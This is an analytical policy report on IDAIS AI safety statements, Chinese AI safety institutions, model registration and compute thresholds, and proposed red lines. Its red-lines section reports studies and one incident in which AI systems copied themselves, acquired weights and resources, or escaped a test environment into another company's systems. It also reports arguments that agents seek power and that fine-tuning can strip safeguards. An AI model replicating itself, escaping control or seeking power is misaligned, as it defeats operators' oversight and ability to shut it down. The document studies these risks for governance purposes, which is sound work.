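| Industry commitments, 2025 | "Security and Safety" | 安全 | *Anquan* |

Because of the double meaning, officials with different concerns could all sincerely say that they support AI *anquan*. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require providers to carry out *anquan* assessments, which are mainly meant to prevent politically sensitive output. In July 2024 the party leadership adopted the goal of an *anquan* supervision system for AI. The official explanation mentioned jobs, privacy and the norms of international relations, though some observers took the goal as a sign that the leadership cared about frontier risks. A provincial official commenting on the goal in the party's newspaper did mention the controllability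 of large models.

The IDAIS signers mostly avoid this ambiguity because they name the dangers they mean. The Chinese text of the Venice statement uses *shikong* (失控), loss of control, which is clearly distinct from censorship. That word is a better guide to whether a later government text addresses the same danger.

The Chinese Venice text translates "safety case" less well, using three different expressions for it. The first, "argument", is accurate. The second is a literal translation that suggests an example or a case study, and the third means a safety report, which a company could fill with descriptions without arguing for anything. The Chinese summary of that proposal also omits "prior to deploying", so someone who reads only the summary would not learn that the argument has to come before release. These look like mistakes by a translator working with a term that has no settled Chinese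 equivalent, but they matter because a Chinese official would read this version.

### CnAISDA

In February 2025, on the sidelines of the AI summit in Paris, Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which they presented as their counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. Its members include Tsinghua, the Beijing Academy of AI, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT. Yao, Xue and Zeng are among its leaders, and Fu announced it to English-speaking readers in a newspaper article. All four had signed IDAIS statements.

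The association has far fewer resources of its own than its British counterpart, which began with £50 million a year and more than 100 staff. As of June 2025, Singer and colleagues could find no separate staff, research teams or budget. The association had an English website but no Chinese one, and it used Tsinghua's address and telephone number. Some of its members test models, but the association itself does not. Its English name puts safety first, but its Chinese name puts development before *anquan*.

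Singer and colleagues trace its origins mainly to the Bletchley summit, where Britain and the United States announced their institutes. At a conference in Beijing in June 2024, comments by Max Tegmark, who had signed the Oxford statement, prompted several Chinese panellists to call for a Chinese institute. Groups in Beijing and Shanghai then competed for the role for months. A network of existing institutions meant the government did not have to choose one group over the others.

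The association's launch document, which Singer and colleagues reprint in both languages, draws more directly on IDAIS. Several of its Chinese phrases closely follow the official Chinese version of the Venice statement, published five months earlier. Both texts describe countries setting up safety institutes one after another to advance testing, research and standards-setting, and they use the same Chinese words for the three tasks. Both cite the international community's positive steps as a sign that cooperation is possible despite geopolitical tension, and both call for further scientific consensus on "risks and red lines". The wording probably came through Xue's and Yao's institutes, which hosted the launch event.

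But the drafters left out registration, safety cases and independent audits, and so dropped every duty that would have fallen on a Chinese developer. They added a central role for the United Nations and help for developing countries, both familiar themes of Chinese diplomacy. They kept the Venice idea of early-warning thresholds only in the English text. In the Chinese text, they asked only for early warning of systems that might cause catastrophe.

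Fu wrote that the association had government support. In July 2025, Huo Fupeng, who heads a centre at the National Development and Reform Commission, the state's economic planning body, became the first official to confirm this publicly. Singer and colleagues had already suspected that the commission was the association's sponsor.

### Promises by companies and a framework from a laboratory

The industry alliance's commitments of December 2024 had 17 signatories. Singer and colleagues call them a domestic version of the Seoul commitments, so the alliance modeled them on a promise that mostly Western companies had made at a government summit, not on an IDAIS text.

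CAICT led the work on an updated version, which CnAISDA released on 26 July 2025, the day after the Shanghai dialogue ended. Five more companies had joined by then, which made 22. Under CnAISDA's *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025), they promise to:

- set up safety teams and manage risks;
- test models before release;
- protect data;
- protect infrastructure;
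- disclose what their models can and cannot do;
- study and prevent frontier risks;
- cooperate internationally.

The companies promise to test large models' general reasoning and their performance in fields such as education, health care, finance and law, but do not mention weapons or loss of control. They also do not promise to respect any red line, let outsiders audit them or stop if a test goes badly. Concordia AI found that the frontier risks remained undefined and that the companies' published examples of good practice were too generic to show what any one company does. Two CAICT researchers, Wei and Hu, had just signed the much stricter Shanghai statement, which suggests that it is easier to sign such demands as an individual than to get 22 companies to accept them.

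The Shanghai AI Laboratory's Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, also from July 2025, is the Chinese text closest in content to the statements. It gives developers both red lines and early-warning indicators. The Venice signers had asked for warning levels below each red line. The framework covers dangers including cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, deception, self-replication and uncontrolled AI research by AI systems. Most of these were on the Beijing list.

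The statements probably had some influence on the framework, since three of the laboratory's researchers were signers. But the laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, had proposed yellow and red lines in July 2024, before the Venice meeting, and the Venice signers said they were building on companies' existing safety policies. The description of the framework also comes from an interested party, Concordia AI, which co-wrote the framework.

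### From the action plan to Xi's speech

The Global AI Governance Action Plan was released at the World AI Conference on 26 July 2025 and makes 13 proposals for international cooperation. These include risk assessments, emergency response, sharing information about threats, more spending on safety research, and platforms for safety tests whose results countries would mutually recognise. The Venice signers had also wanted countries to recognise each other's safety frameworks, but nothing in the plan's wording or history links it to them. Much of the plan continues earlier official policy. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published its *Global AI Governance Initiative*, which called for joint work on risk and equal weight for development and *anquan*, in October 2023, before the Oxford statement came out. Concordia AI notes that the plan appeared under the conference's name, with no government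 body responsible for carrying it out.

Chinese regulators were also working on frontier risks independently. In 2024, a standards committee issued China's first AI Safety Governance Framework, with "substantial treatment of frontier AI risks", according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17*. The framework had reached version 3.0 by 2026. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* reports that China's revised Cybersecurity Law gained a clause on AI.

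China's leaders also hear from scientists outside IDAIS. In April 2025 the Politburo held its second study session on AI, and the official summary included a warning about "unprecedented risks and challenges". Zheng Nanning, a former university president who has signed none of the four statements, briefed the Politburo at the session. Three months later he warned publicly that AI in charge of its own training could move beyond human control.

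On 17 July 2026, Xi himself opened the World AI Conference. According to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), he asked countries to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control" and to keep AI under human control at all times. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies writes in DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of comments by China specialists, that this was his first known use of *shikong* ("loss of control") about AI, though in January he had used it about future technologies in general.

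The Venice signers had used the word *shikong* 22 months earlier, but it is the ordinary Chinese word for loss of control, so its use in the speech isn't evidence that Xi or his speechwriters had read their statement. Xue's committee had already demanded in its 2021 norms that AI always stay under human control. If the signers influenced the speech, it was more likely through years of advice within China than through anything they signed with foreigners.

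### Real concern or a seat at the table

There is good evidence that the best-known signers mean what they sign. Singer and colleagues found worries about catastrophic AI among Chinese experts from the late 2010s, before there were summits on the subject. Xue and Zhang Hongjiang also voice these worries to Chinese audiences. In March 2024 Xue told a magazine run by a state news agency that all countries have an obvious common interest in not losing control of AI, and suggested global rules like those for civil aviation. The same month, Zhang called for companies to spend at least 10 or 15 per cent of their research budgets on safety because AI might cause human extinction. That is less than half the share he had just endorsed in the Beijing statement. His remarks suggest that he is sincere about the danger but signed a stronger demand than he would make on his own.

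The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants an international halt to the most dangerous AI development, gives the fullest list of evidence for the Chinese government's sincerity. Besides Xi's speech, MIRI quotes China's UN ambassador, who said in 2023 that humans should be able to "press the stop button at critical moments", and Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang, who warned against reckless competition in 2025. It also cites Xi's 2024 agreement with President Biden that AI should not control nuclear weapons. Apart from that agreement, nearly all of this evidence consists of statements, and MIRI has a strong reason to look for a willing partner in Beijing.

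Singer and colleagues make a more practical argument. Dangerous capabilities could appear first in a Chinese laboratory, and an accident at home would cause China's leaders more trouble than one abroad. A government that cares about stability could want safety measures for that reason alone.

On the other reading, the Chinese authorities put growth first and use AI safety mainly to gain influence abroad. Singer and colleagues think the government's main reason for supporting CnAISDA is likely that it wants to participate globally. The association's design is consistent with this, since it talks to foreigners and has no regulatory role. In a preview of the meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), researchers at Fu's own centre, Tsinghua CISS, predicted that the American-hosted network, which did not include China, would set the direction of global AI governance.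 CnAISDA appeared three months later.

Fu's article also defended open-source models, the speciality of China's developers, against Bengio's warnings that they could become dangerous. She argued that open models make it easier to find faults. She may simply have believed this, but her view also suits Chinese industry.

Xi's speech also supports this reading. The first of his four points was about innovation and AI as a new engine of growth, according to the text in People's Daily (2026). Arcesati doubts that Chinese leaders worry as Western researchers do about AI pursuing its own goals. An essay in the party's main theoretical journal, published the day before the speech, treated preserving people's judgement and power in general as part of human control. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group sees a real shift in the attention Xi gave to safety, but links it to the success of Chinese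 models, because a country that wants to lead has to address its foreign customers' worries. She leaves open whether action will follow.

The two readings conflict less than they seem to, because most of the evidence for sincerity is about the signers, while most of the evidence for calculation is about the government. Singer and colleagues accept both readings, which fits the record best. A government that wanted a place in the international discussion needed people whom foreigners would trust. It supported a body led by scientists who had spent years warning about catastrophe, though its reasons may have differed from theirs.

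What the leadership is willing to impose on Chinese developers will show whether it shares the signers' concern. In July 2026, Lu judged that the requirements on the underlying models were still modest. Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China expects more testing before release and tighter limits on what companies may publish, which would place some burden on them. Xi and President Trump agreed in May 2026 to start a government dialogue on AI, the first since May 2024. In *China and the US Should Jointly Advance AI Safety*, Xiao (2026), the deputy director of Fu's centre, hopes for practical cooperation in that dialogue. She also reports that Liang Wenfeng, the head of DeepSeek, and Tang Jie of Zhipu have begun to speak publicly about preparing for human-level AI, with safety evaluation among the themes. Tang had signed in Venice, but DeepSeek does not appear on any of the lists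 of signatories.

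## Registration of advanced models and training runs

Registration requires developers to tell a government when they have a model or training run above a set threshold. The Oxford signers put it first among the domestic rules they wanted, because governments could not see what AI developers were building. It also appeared in the Beijing and Venice statements and in the Science paper. A few months before the Oxford meeting, in July 2023, the Carnegie Endowment had already published a plan for national registries of large generative models, with a threshold near or slightly above the abilities of GPT-4.

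### What each text asks for

| Text | What the register covers | Threshold | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford | Creation, sale or use of a model, including open-source copies and derivatives | Capability | To show governments risks they cannot yet see |
| Beijing | Models and training runs | Compute or capability | To show a government the most advanced AI within its borders and give it levers against dangerous models |
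| Science paper | Key information on frontier systems and their data sets, throughout their life cycle | None stated | To identify risks |
| Venice | Models, with disclosures | None stated | To give every state a minimum of preparedness |

The Oxford statement (IDAIS, 2023) has the broadest wording. Its term "use" could cover every office with a chatbot subscription, but the signers presumably meant organisations that run a copy of the model themselves. Covering those organisations matters once a developer has put a model online for anyone to download.

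A model's capability is hard to know in advance, so under the Oxford rule a developer could register the model's "creation" only when training was well under way. The IDAIS Beijing statement avoids this problem by extending registration to training runs and allowing a compute threshold, but it no longer mentions open-source copies or derivatives.

The Beijing signers also wanted registration to give governments "levers to stem distribution and operation of dangerous models". A register alone can't do that, because officials who learn of a dangerous model still need the legal power to stop it.

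According to IDAIS, the signers in Venice wanted national safety authorities to commit to registration, incident reporting and contingency plans through an international agreement. They also wanted an international body to ensure that every state had at least these measures.

### What a register would contain

None of the groups drafted a registration form, but their aims imply most of what one would require. Before a large training run, the developer would give its name, an emergency contact, the planned compute, the data centre and a description of the training data. When training ended, it would add the actual compute and the results of safety tests. On release, it would state who can use the model and whether they can download it, and it would later report major modifications. A company that hosts another developer's open model would file a shorter entry.

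With registration, officials would know whom to call and which hosts had copies if a model turned out to be dangerous. They would need this information to carry out the Oxford demand to shut down every copy of a system that crosses a red line. They could also decide which developers to audit, and they would notice if several companies were planning much larger training runs than before. The Science paper's proposal for rules that tighten at set milestones requires the government to know when a developer reaches one.

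### The arithmetic of compute thresholds

A developer can estimate the compute for a training run, measured in operations, as about 6 × the number of parameters × the number of training tokens. Parameters are the numbers in the model that training adjusts, and tokens are the words and word fragments in the training data. For each token, making a prediction takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter, and calculating how to adjust the parameter takes about four more operations.

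A model with 10¹² parameters and 2 × 10¹³ training tokens therefore takes

6 × 10¹² × 2 × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations.

That is just above the threshold of 10²⁶ operations in *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) and New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. It is twelve times the European Union's threshold. According to the European Commission's guidelines (2025), EU law presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

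Suppose somebody downloads this model and fine-tunes it, which means training it a little further on specialized data. Fine-tuning on 10⁹ tokens adds 6 × 10¹² × 10⁹ = 6 × 10²¹ operations, one twenty-thousandth of the original run. That can be enough to remove a model's safeguards or make it better at a dangerous task, but on its own it falls far below any of these thresholds, so it mattered that the Oxford signers named derivatives.

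California and New York dealt with only part of this problem. Their laws count the original run and all later fine-tuning, so a developer cannot avoid the threshold by dividing its own training into stages. But both laws define a frontier developer as a person who has used, or intends to use, that much compute. On the natural reading, an outsider who spends 6 × 10²¹ operations on someone else's model is not a frontier developer and has no obligations under either law. The Commission's 2025 guidelines have a similar gap, because someone who modifies a model generally becomes responsible for it only if the modification takes more than a third of the original compute.

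A model's size can also be a poor guide to the computation used to train it, because many developers now build models that use only some of their parameters for each token. If the model in the example used a tenth of them, training it on the same data would take 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, well below the American threshold and barely above the European one.

Reasoning-time compute is the calculation a trained model does to produce an answer. Each token it writes takes about two operations per parameter, so the model in the example needs 2 × 10¹⁷ operations to write 100,000 tokens of reasoning, a tiny fraction of the compute used to train it. A user can pay for a hundred times as much reasoning and often get a much better answer, but the training compute listed in the register stays the same. A register would be more informative if developers also had to report test results and how much reasoning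 the tests allowed.

Efficiency gains gradually undermine a fixed compute threshold. If training algorithms keep improving 2.5-fold a year, the rate that Bengio and colleagues give, then after three years a developer needs about a sixteenth of the compute for the same result. A capability that once took 10²⁶ operations would then take 6.4 × 10²⁴, which is below even the European threshold. Meanwhile, the largest training runs keep growing, and models that are no longer near the frontier also cross the threshold. A fixed threshold therefore comes to include models of little concern and to miss smaller ones that are as capable as those the legislators had in mind.

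### Data centres, incidents and whistleblowers

A register depends on developers to file honestly. The signers therefore asked for other sources of information as well.

The Oxford signers wanted governments to monitor large data centres, and Bengio and colleagues wanted them to monitor the use of supercomputers. Neither group specified what to record. Monitoring could expose a large unregistered run, but not the fine-tuning that produces a dangerous derivative. If a chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and in practice manages 40 per cent of that, the original run in the example would occupy about 39,000 chips for 90 days, which a data-centre operator could hardly overlook. The fine-tuning would need only about 170 chips for one day, which would look like ordinary business.

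California came close to adopting a modest version. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), a September analysis for members of the state Assembly, still summarised the bill as requiring operators of computing clusters to collect information about their customers. Neither the law that passed nor New York's law includes this requirement.

Incident reporting has fared better. The Science paper and every IDAIS text except the Beijing one call for it, and California and New York have both made it compulsory. California gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident". New York gives them 72 hours, under the New York State Legislature's *Section 1422* (2026). If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, developers in either state must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

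However, the definition of an incident is narrow. It covers the theft of a frontier model, or loss of control of one, only if death or injury results. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, defined as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single event. The only other case is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

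California's reporting rules could miss incidents like the one described in StateScoop's *New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026). In July 2026, a swarm of AI agents broke out of an internal test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a model-sharing platform. The developer would have had to report this in California only if somebody was hurt, the damage was enormous, or the agents' behaviour met the test for deception. The Venice signers had proposed central incident databases so that governments could spot risks early, but a state that receives reports mainly of deaths and disasters will learn about risks late.

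The public will learn even less, because both states exempt the reports from public-records requests and will publish only anonymised yearly summaries, California from 2027 and New York from 2028. Officials may share reports with other government bodies. Narayan (2026) suggests in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* that New York could do this through a platform that financial regulators already use.

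Whistleblowers are the other check on what companies file. Of the texts, only the Science paper recommends protecting them. California now forbids frontier developers from retaliating against certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law. If such an employee shows that the report contributed to an action such as dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have taken the same action anyway. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who files a report through it.

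The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical incidents, so an engineer who discovers a danger while training models may not be covered. The earlier Assembly analysis described a bill that protected employees and contractors generally. Engineers can still rely on California's general whistleblower law if they report a legal violation, but not every serious danger is illegal. New York's RAISE Act has no section on whistleblowers.

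### What governments had in place by late 2026

| System | What the government receives | Trigger | Main gap against the proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Notice of each model, within two weeks | 10²⁵ operations | Few facts about the model; most derivatives escape |
| China's filing system | A filing and assessment for each public service | Public services that could influence opinion | Training runs and internal models |
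| California SB 53 | Incident reports and risk summaries | 10²⁶ operations; revenue over $500 million for some duties | No register |
| New York RAISE Act | Company details, incident reports and risk summaries | 10²⁶ operations and revenue over $500 million for registration | No register of models or runs |
| US federal framework | Access to top models up to 30 days before release | Voluntary participation | No duty to file |

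The European system comes closest to what the signers wanted. According to the European Commission's *Article 52*, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. Developers usually know a run's size when they plan it, so the deadline can fall before training ends or even begins. The Commission can also designate a model as having systemic risk when no one has notified it, and it must keep a public list of such models. The scientists did not ask for a public list in any of their texts.

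The notice need only show that the model meets the threshold, which is much less than providing "key information" throughout the model's life. The system is also still being phased in. DLA Piper's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) says the duties took effect on 2 August 2025. For models already on the market by that date, companies have until August 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

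China's filing system predates the Oxford statement. Since August 2023, companies have had to complete the *anquan* assessment described earlier and then file with the Cyberspace Administration of China any generative AI service that could influence public opinion. By the end of 2024, the administration had accepted filings for about 300 services. In practice this is stricter than registration, because a company cannot simply notify the authorities and launch. But the filing concerns what a service may tell the public. It has no compute threshold and does not cover powerful models that companies train and keep for internal use.

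California has no register. Developers publish a report when they release a frontier model, giving facts such as its release date, languages and intended uses, and large developers add summaries of their risk assessments. Large developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of unreleased models, normally every three months. New York has the same rule. These summaries partly meet the Oxford signers' demand that developers share risk assessments with the authorities. But officials depend on developers' own assessments and have no independent record of which models each developer holds.

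New York's register covers companies rather than the models and training runs the signers proposed registering. Under *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, a large developer must file a statement with its names and addresses, its main owners and three contacts, and renew it at least every two years. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.1% of the revenue of the smallest company covered. The developer doesn't have to list its models or training runs, but the statement must contain "all the information required by the office", so the state's new AI office may be able to ask for a list of models without a new law.

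It is unclear whether New York's new AI oversight office will have enough staff to read the filings it receives. Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, reported the office's first full-time hire in September, little more than three months before the RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The registration portal opened in November, according to SUNY's *Gov Launches New AI Research Institute* (2026). A week later, the state's attorney general announced a separate AI enforcement unit, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

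At the end of October 2026, two New York legislators introduced a bill to succeed the RAISE Act, called the RAISE Act 2.0. It would cover any frontier developer that had spent more than $1 billion on its models over three years, including one with no product or revenue. Developers would report each quarter how much of their AI research they had automated. The state's AI office could also limit the compute they use for training and automated research when necessary to reduce catastrophic risks, according to StateScoop. This would be the kind of control the Beijing signers wanted.

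A US executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework in which developers give the federal government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. Officials can learn more from a working model than from a registration form. But developers can decline, and because the framework is tied to release, it doesn't cover training runs or models that companies keep internal.

### Objections

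Open-source developers have the best reason to complain about the Oxford wording. Someone who publishes a model can't know who downloads it, and its users may produce thousands of derivatives, many of them hobby projects. A duty to register each one would burden harmless people, and the dangerous ones would ignore it. Governments could limit the duty to the original developer and to companies that host copies or derivatives on a large scale. Most hobbyists would then be exempt, and officials would still know where the main copies are. The limited duty wouldn't cover the malicious user with 170 rented chips, but no register is likely to catch that person.

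Industry groups also object to the burden on companies. Chamber of Progress, a technology industry association, told California's legislators that SB 53 would make developers document speculative risks and could drive AI development out of the state. The bill's supporters replied that it required little of large companies beyond what they already did voluntarily, and nothing of small ones. The supporters are more convincing, at least about registration, because a company that can pay for 10²⁶ operations can also afford the paperwork. New York also exempts academic research at the state's accredited universities, which is consistent with the Science paper's aim of sparing low-risk academic work.

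Evasion is harder to address. A company could train abroad, understate its compute or stay just below the threshold. It could also train a small model on a larger one's answers, which passes on some of the larger model's skill with little compute. New York partly deals with relocation by applying its law to models that operate in the state, wherever the developer trained them. The Commission's power to designate models helps against false or missing notices, but only if the Commission learns of the model. To detect a secret model that never reaches a customer, a government would need data-centre records or an informant. Legislators have mostly left out or narrowed the companion measures that would provide these.

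Critics are right that thresholds become outdated. An analysis on artificialintelligenceact.eu cites estimates that hundreds of models will exceed the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ floating-point operations within a few years, up from a handful when the law passed. It recommends that the Commission update the threshold and consider measures of capability. Chamber of Progress also preferred a test based on capability to one based on cost, because some small models are dangerous and some expensive ones are not. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must review the state's definitions every year and favor those that outsiders can verify and developers can apply before training, and compute meets both criteria better than capability does.

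Compute is a reasonable trigger for registration even though it is a poor measure of danger. A low threshold does little harm if developers who cross it only have to file a short form. In the EU, crossing the threshold also brings further obligations, so including a model by mistake costs its developer much more, and companies have a reason to press for a higher threshold. A government could keep its register broad and reserve the expensive duties for the few most powerful systems by setting a separate threshold for each.

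## Red lines for AI systems

A register shows which powerful models exist, but officials still have to decide which are too dangerous to run. The Oxford signers wanted governments to define red lines in advance. If a system crossed one, its operators would have to shut it down immediately, along with every copy. The Beijing signers then listed five lines, and the Shanghai signers asked for lines on behaviour that outsiders could verify. AI systems improved quickly, and by December 2026 they had crossed the Beijing line on cyberattacks in tests and were close to the lines on self-improvement and weapons.

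### The shutdown demand from Oxford

In the Oxford text, as IDAIS published it, the signers recommend "clear red lines that, if crossed, mandate immediate termination of an AI system".

Such a shutdown would start with somebody noticing the violation and reporting it to an authority that can act. The authority would then find the copies of the model, which is fairly easy if only the developer runs it, in a few known data centres. Operators would stop the running copies and lock away or delete the weights, the trained numbers from which anyone could start the model again. The signers wanted the procedure to be safe as well as rapid, presumably because hospitals or power companies might depend on the system by then. They also asked governments to cooperate to build and preserve this ability.

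Including every copy makes technical sense because all copies have the same weights, so if one has a dangerous tendency, the others have it too. But the rule would be extremely expensive for a company whose model has hundreds of millions of users, and a developer who faces that penalty has a reason not to look hard for violations. The signers did not say whether the developer could repair the system and restart it, or keep a copy for study.

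Five months later, the Beijing signers listed red lines but left out the automatic shutdown. They mentioned enforcement mechanisms and levers against dangerous models, but did not say what should happen to a system that crosses a line. So neither statement attaches a specific consequence to a specific line. The Shanghai signers may have revived the idea of an off switch. *WAIC 2025* (2025), a user-posted article on the Chinese portal NetEase, reports that they asked for a "power-off function at any time", but the organisers' own summary mentions only safety evaluations, simulated attacks and monitoring.

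### The five lines from Beijing

Three of the five lines concern capabilities. A system must not be able to copy or improve itself without human approval and help, carry out damaging cyberattacks on its own, or mislead its makers about the other dangers. The line on power seeking forbids certain actions, and the line on weapons concerns the help a system gives people.

| Red line | What it bans | Undefined words | Position in December 2026 |
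|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous replication or improvement | A capability | "assistance", "similar" | Approached |
| Power seeking | A behaviour | "unduly", "influence" | Cannot be judged as written |
| Assisting weapon development | Help to people | "substantially", "actors" | Approached; nobody can rule out that a system has crossed it |
| Cyberattacks | A capability | "serious", "equivalent harm" | Crossed in tests |
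| Deception | A capability | "consistently" | Cannot be judged, though there are warning signs |

Developers can test whether a system has a banned capability before it causes harm, but banning capabilities also rules out systems that would never misuse them. A system violates a ban on behaviour only when it acts, and by then it may be too late to prevent harm. Most existing law avoids both problems by restricting people instead. The EU's AI Act, for instance, bans some uses of AI that lawmakers considered unacceptable, according to The Verge Today.

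FAR.AI's announcement of the Beijing meeting, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, describes all five red lines, including the one on power seeking, as bans on developing systems capable of crossing them. This is stricter than the wording the scientists signed.

It is also unclear whether "AI system" means the trained model alone or the whole product, including its filters, access limits and monitoring. If a model is capable of copying itself but cannot access its own weights, the developer has already broken a line that applies to the model, but complies with one that applies to the product as long as it keeps the weights inaccessible. The signers wrote "system" in all five lines, which slightly favours the product reading. But they also wanted the lines to apply to systems in development, before many of the product's safeguards exist.

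The Beijing signers called their list of red lines "non-exhaustive" and promised to build on it at future dialogues. In Venice they referred to it without changing it. According to The Future Society, participants in the 2025 Athens meeting discussed several subjects that the list omits, including children's safety and the autonomous control of critical infrastructure. In a 2023 speech that MIRI quotes, China's UN ambassador asked for a guarantee that "autonomous machine killing does not occur", but the Beijing signers did not take that up either.

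The widest test of models against red lines of this kind came from the Shanghai AI Laboratory in July 2025. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* evaluated 18 leading models and sorted them into three zones. Developers can release green-zone models with routine monitoring, but yellow-zone models need stronger safeguards and a controlled release, and developers should suspend development or deployment of red-zone models. The paper found no model in the red zone for any risk it tested.

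These results are only partly reassuring, because the laboratory set its own lines and a model that stays below them may still cross one of the Beijing lines. Concordia AI, whose staff contributed to the report, lists seven risks in the underlying framework, and power seeking is not one of them. The models also date from mid-2025, so in late 2026 the results are more useful as a baseline than as a description of the frontier.

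### Autonomous replication or improvement

Copying and improving are quite different, though the signers put them under one heading. A model consists of files and a program that runs them, so a system that can operate a computer and access its own files does not need great intelligence to copy itself.

In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024), Xudong Pan and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai tested whether AI systems could replicate themselves. They connected two freely available models to software that let them run commands on the computer where their own files were stored, then told each system to replicate itself. A trial counted as a success if a separate, working copy was running at the end. Meta's Llama 3.1 (70 billion parameters) succeeded in 50 per cent of trials, and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 (72 billion) in 90 per cent. In a larger study in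 March 2025, the group reported that 11 of 32 systems could replicate themselves, including some small enough to run on a personal computer. Pan signed the Shanghai statement in July 2025.

The main criticism is that Pan and colleagues removed nearly everything that makes replication difficult or dangerous. The systems had access to the files, the copy stayed on the same machine, and nobody tried to stop the copying. The systems had also been told to copy themselves, which could be called explicit human approval. On this view, the researchers gave an alarming title to a demonstration of computing skill.

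The criticism of the title is fair, but the experiment still matters because the Beijing signers defined this red line by what a system is able to do. A system that can copy itself when asked has the skill to do so unasked. It is uncertain whether it could manage in the outside world, where it would need money and computers and somebody would be looking for it.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, built a harder test around these needs. In *RepliBench* (2025), Sid Black and colleagues divided replication into four parts: obtaining resources, getting the model's weights, installing them on new computers, and continuing to run there. The best of the five models tested had a better than even chance of solving a task within ten attempts in 15 of 20 task groups. The models still had trouble passing identity checks and keeping a copy running for long. Black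 and colleagues concluded that none of the models was a credible threat yet, but that their abilities were improving fast. The Shanghai laboratory's results from the same year are similar, with most models in the green zone for self-replication and a few reasoning models in the yellow.

Improvement is now the more pressing half of the red line. In July 2025, the Shanghai laboratory found that no model had crossed its yellow line for uncontrolled AI research. By late 2026, AI systems write most of the code at the leading laboratories and do a growing share of the research behind new models. People still choose the projects and approve the large training runs, so the companies can say they have not crossed the red line.

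The signers ruled out AI systems improving themselves "without explicit human approval and assistance". Read literally, this requires both, which would forbid fully automated AI research. If a company approved an automated research programme and then let it build a stronger model by itself, the system would have crossed the red line, because it had approval but no assistance. If the signers meant "approval *or* assistance", approval alone would be enough, and nearly all fully automated AI research would be permitted. It is also unclear whether one approval at the start covers the thousands of decisions that follow.

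AI systems have shown the basic skill needed to copy themselves, but not that they can survive outside test environments. They are also approaching the red line on self-improvement, with their developers' encouragement. To know how close they are, an inspector would need figures on how much AI research is automated, which the proposed RAISE Act 2.0 in New York would require.

### Power seeking

Hinton explained the reason for this line at the World AI Conference in July 2025. He argued that an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself, will try to survive and to achieve the goals people give it, and that more control helps with both (Yicai Global, *'AI Godfather' Geoffrey Hinton Warns About AI Takeover Risks at WAIC*). The argument also applies to harmless goals. A system that has to book as many hotel rooms as possible can book more with more money, more accounts and nobody to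 interrupt it.

As explained earlier, the signers forbade only actions that "unduly" increase a system's power and influence, and an inspector cannot test for that.

A regulator could replace "unduly" with "beyond what the operator authorised". Before starting the system, the operator would list the accounts and computers it may use and how much money it may spend, and inspectors would later compare this list with the logs. This definition works well for access and money but not for influence over people, since no operator can list every opinion a system is allowed to change. It also does not prevent an operator from authorising too much.

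By this narrower standard, at least one group of systems has probably crossed the line. In July 2026, agents broke out of an internal test environment and entered Hugging Face's systems, gaining access that nobody had meant to give them. It is harder to say whether they increased their power "unduly" in the signers' sense. Their goal may have been quite limited, and the signers did not say whether a system must seek power or only take it.

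### Assisting weapon development

Under this red line, an AI system must not "substantially increase the ability of actors" to design weapons of mass destruction, and it must not "violate" the conventions on biological and chemical weapons. An AI system is not a party to the conventions and can hardly violate them, so the signers must have meant that it should not help people do so. On that reading, the ban is wider for biological and chemical weapons than for nuclear ones, because the two conventions also prohibit producing and stockpiling the weapons.

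Whether help is substantial depends on what people could do without it. An answer that helps a beginner a lot may teach an expert nothing. Researchers can measure the difference by giving two groups a harmless substitute task, one with the AI model and one with only the internet. If 10 per cent of people succeed without the model and 15 per cent with it, the model has raised the success rate by half, or by five percentage points, which sounds less substantial. The signers gave no figure for what counts as substantial, and they did not say whether "actors" means beginners, trained scientists or governments.

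Companies have come close enough to this line to take precautions. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would give significant help to people with a basic technical education. In July, OpenAI took a similar precaution with its ChatGPT agent, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the agent could give such help. The Shanghai laboratory could not rule out that most of its 18 models were in the yellow zone for biological and chemical risks, and it wanted deeper study before going further. According to Concordia AI, Yu Xiaohui, the head of CAICT, publicly warned in the same week that people could misuse advanced AI for such weapons.

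All three organisations could do little more than state what they could not rule out, since nobody can run the decisive experiment of letting people try to build a weapon, and results from substitute tasks could be wrong in either direction. At the London dialogue in 2026, the signers judged that the risks of biological misuse were "not far behind" those of cyberattacks, according to Tsinghua University. It is reasonable to say that models have approached this red line, and one may already have crossed it without anybody being able to prove it.

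### Cyberattacks

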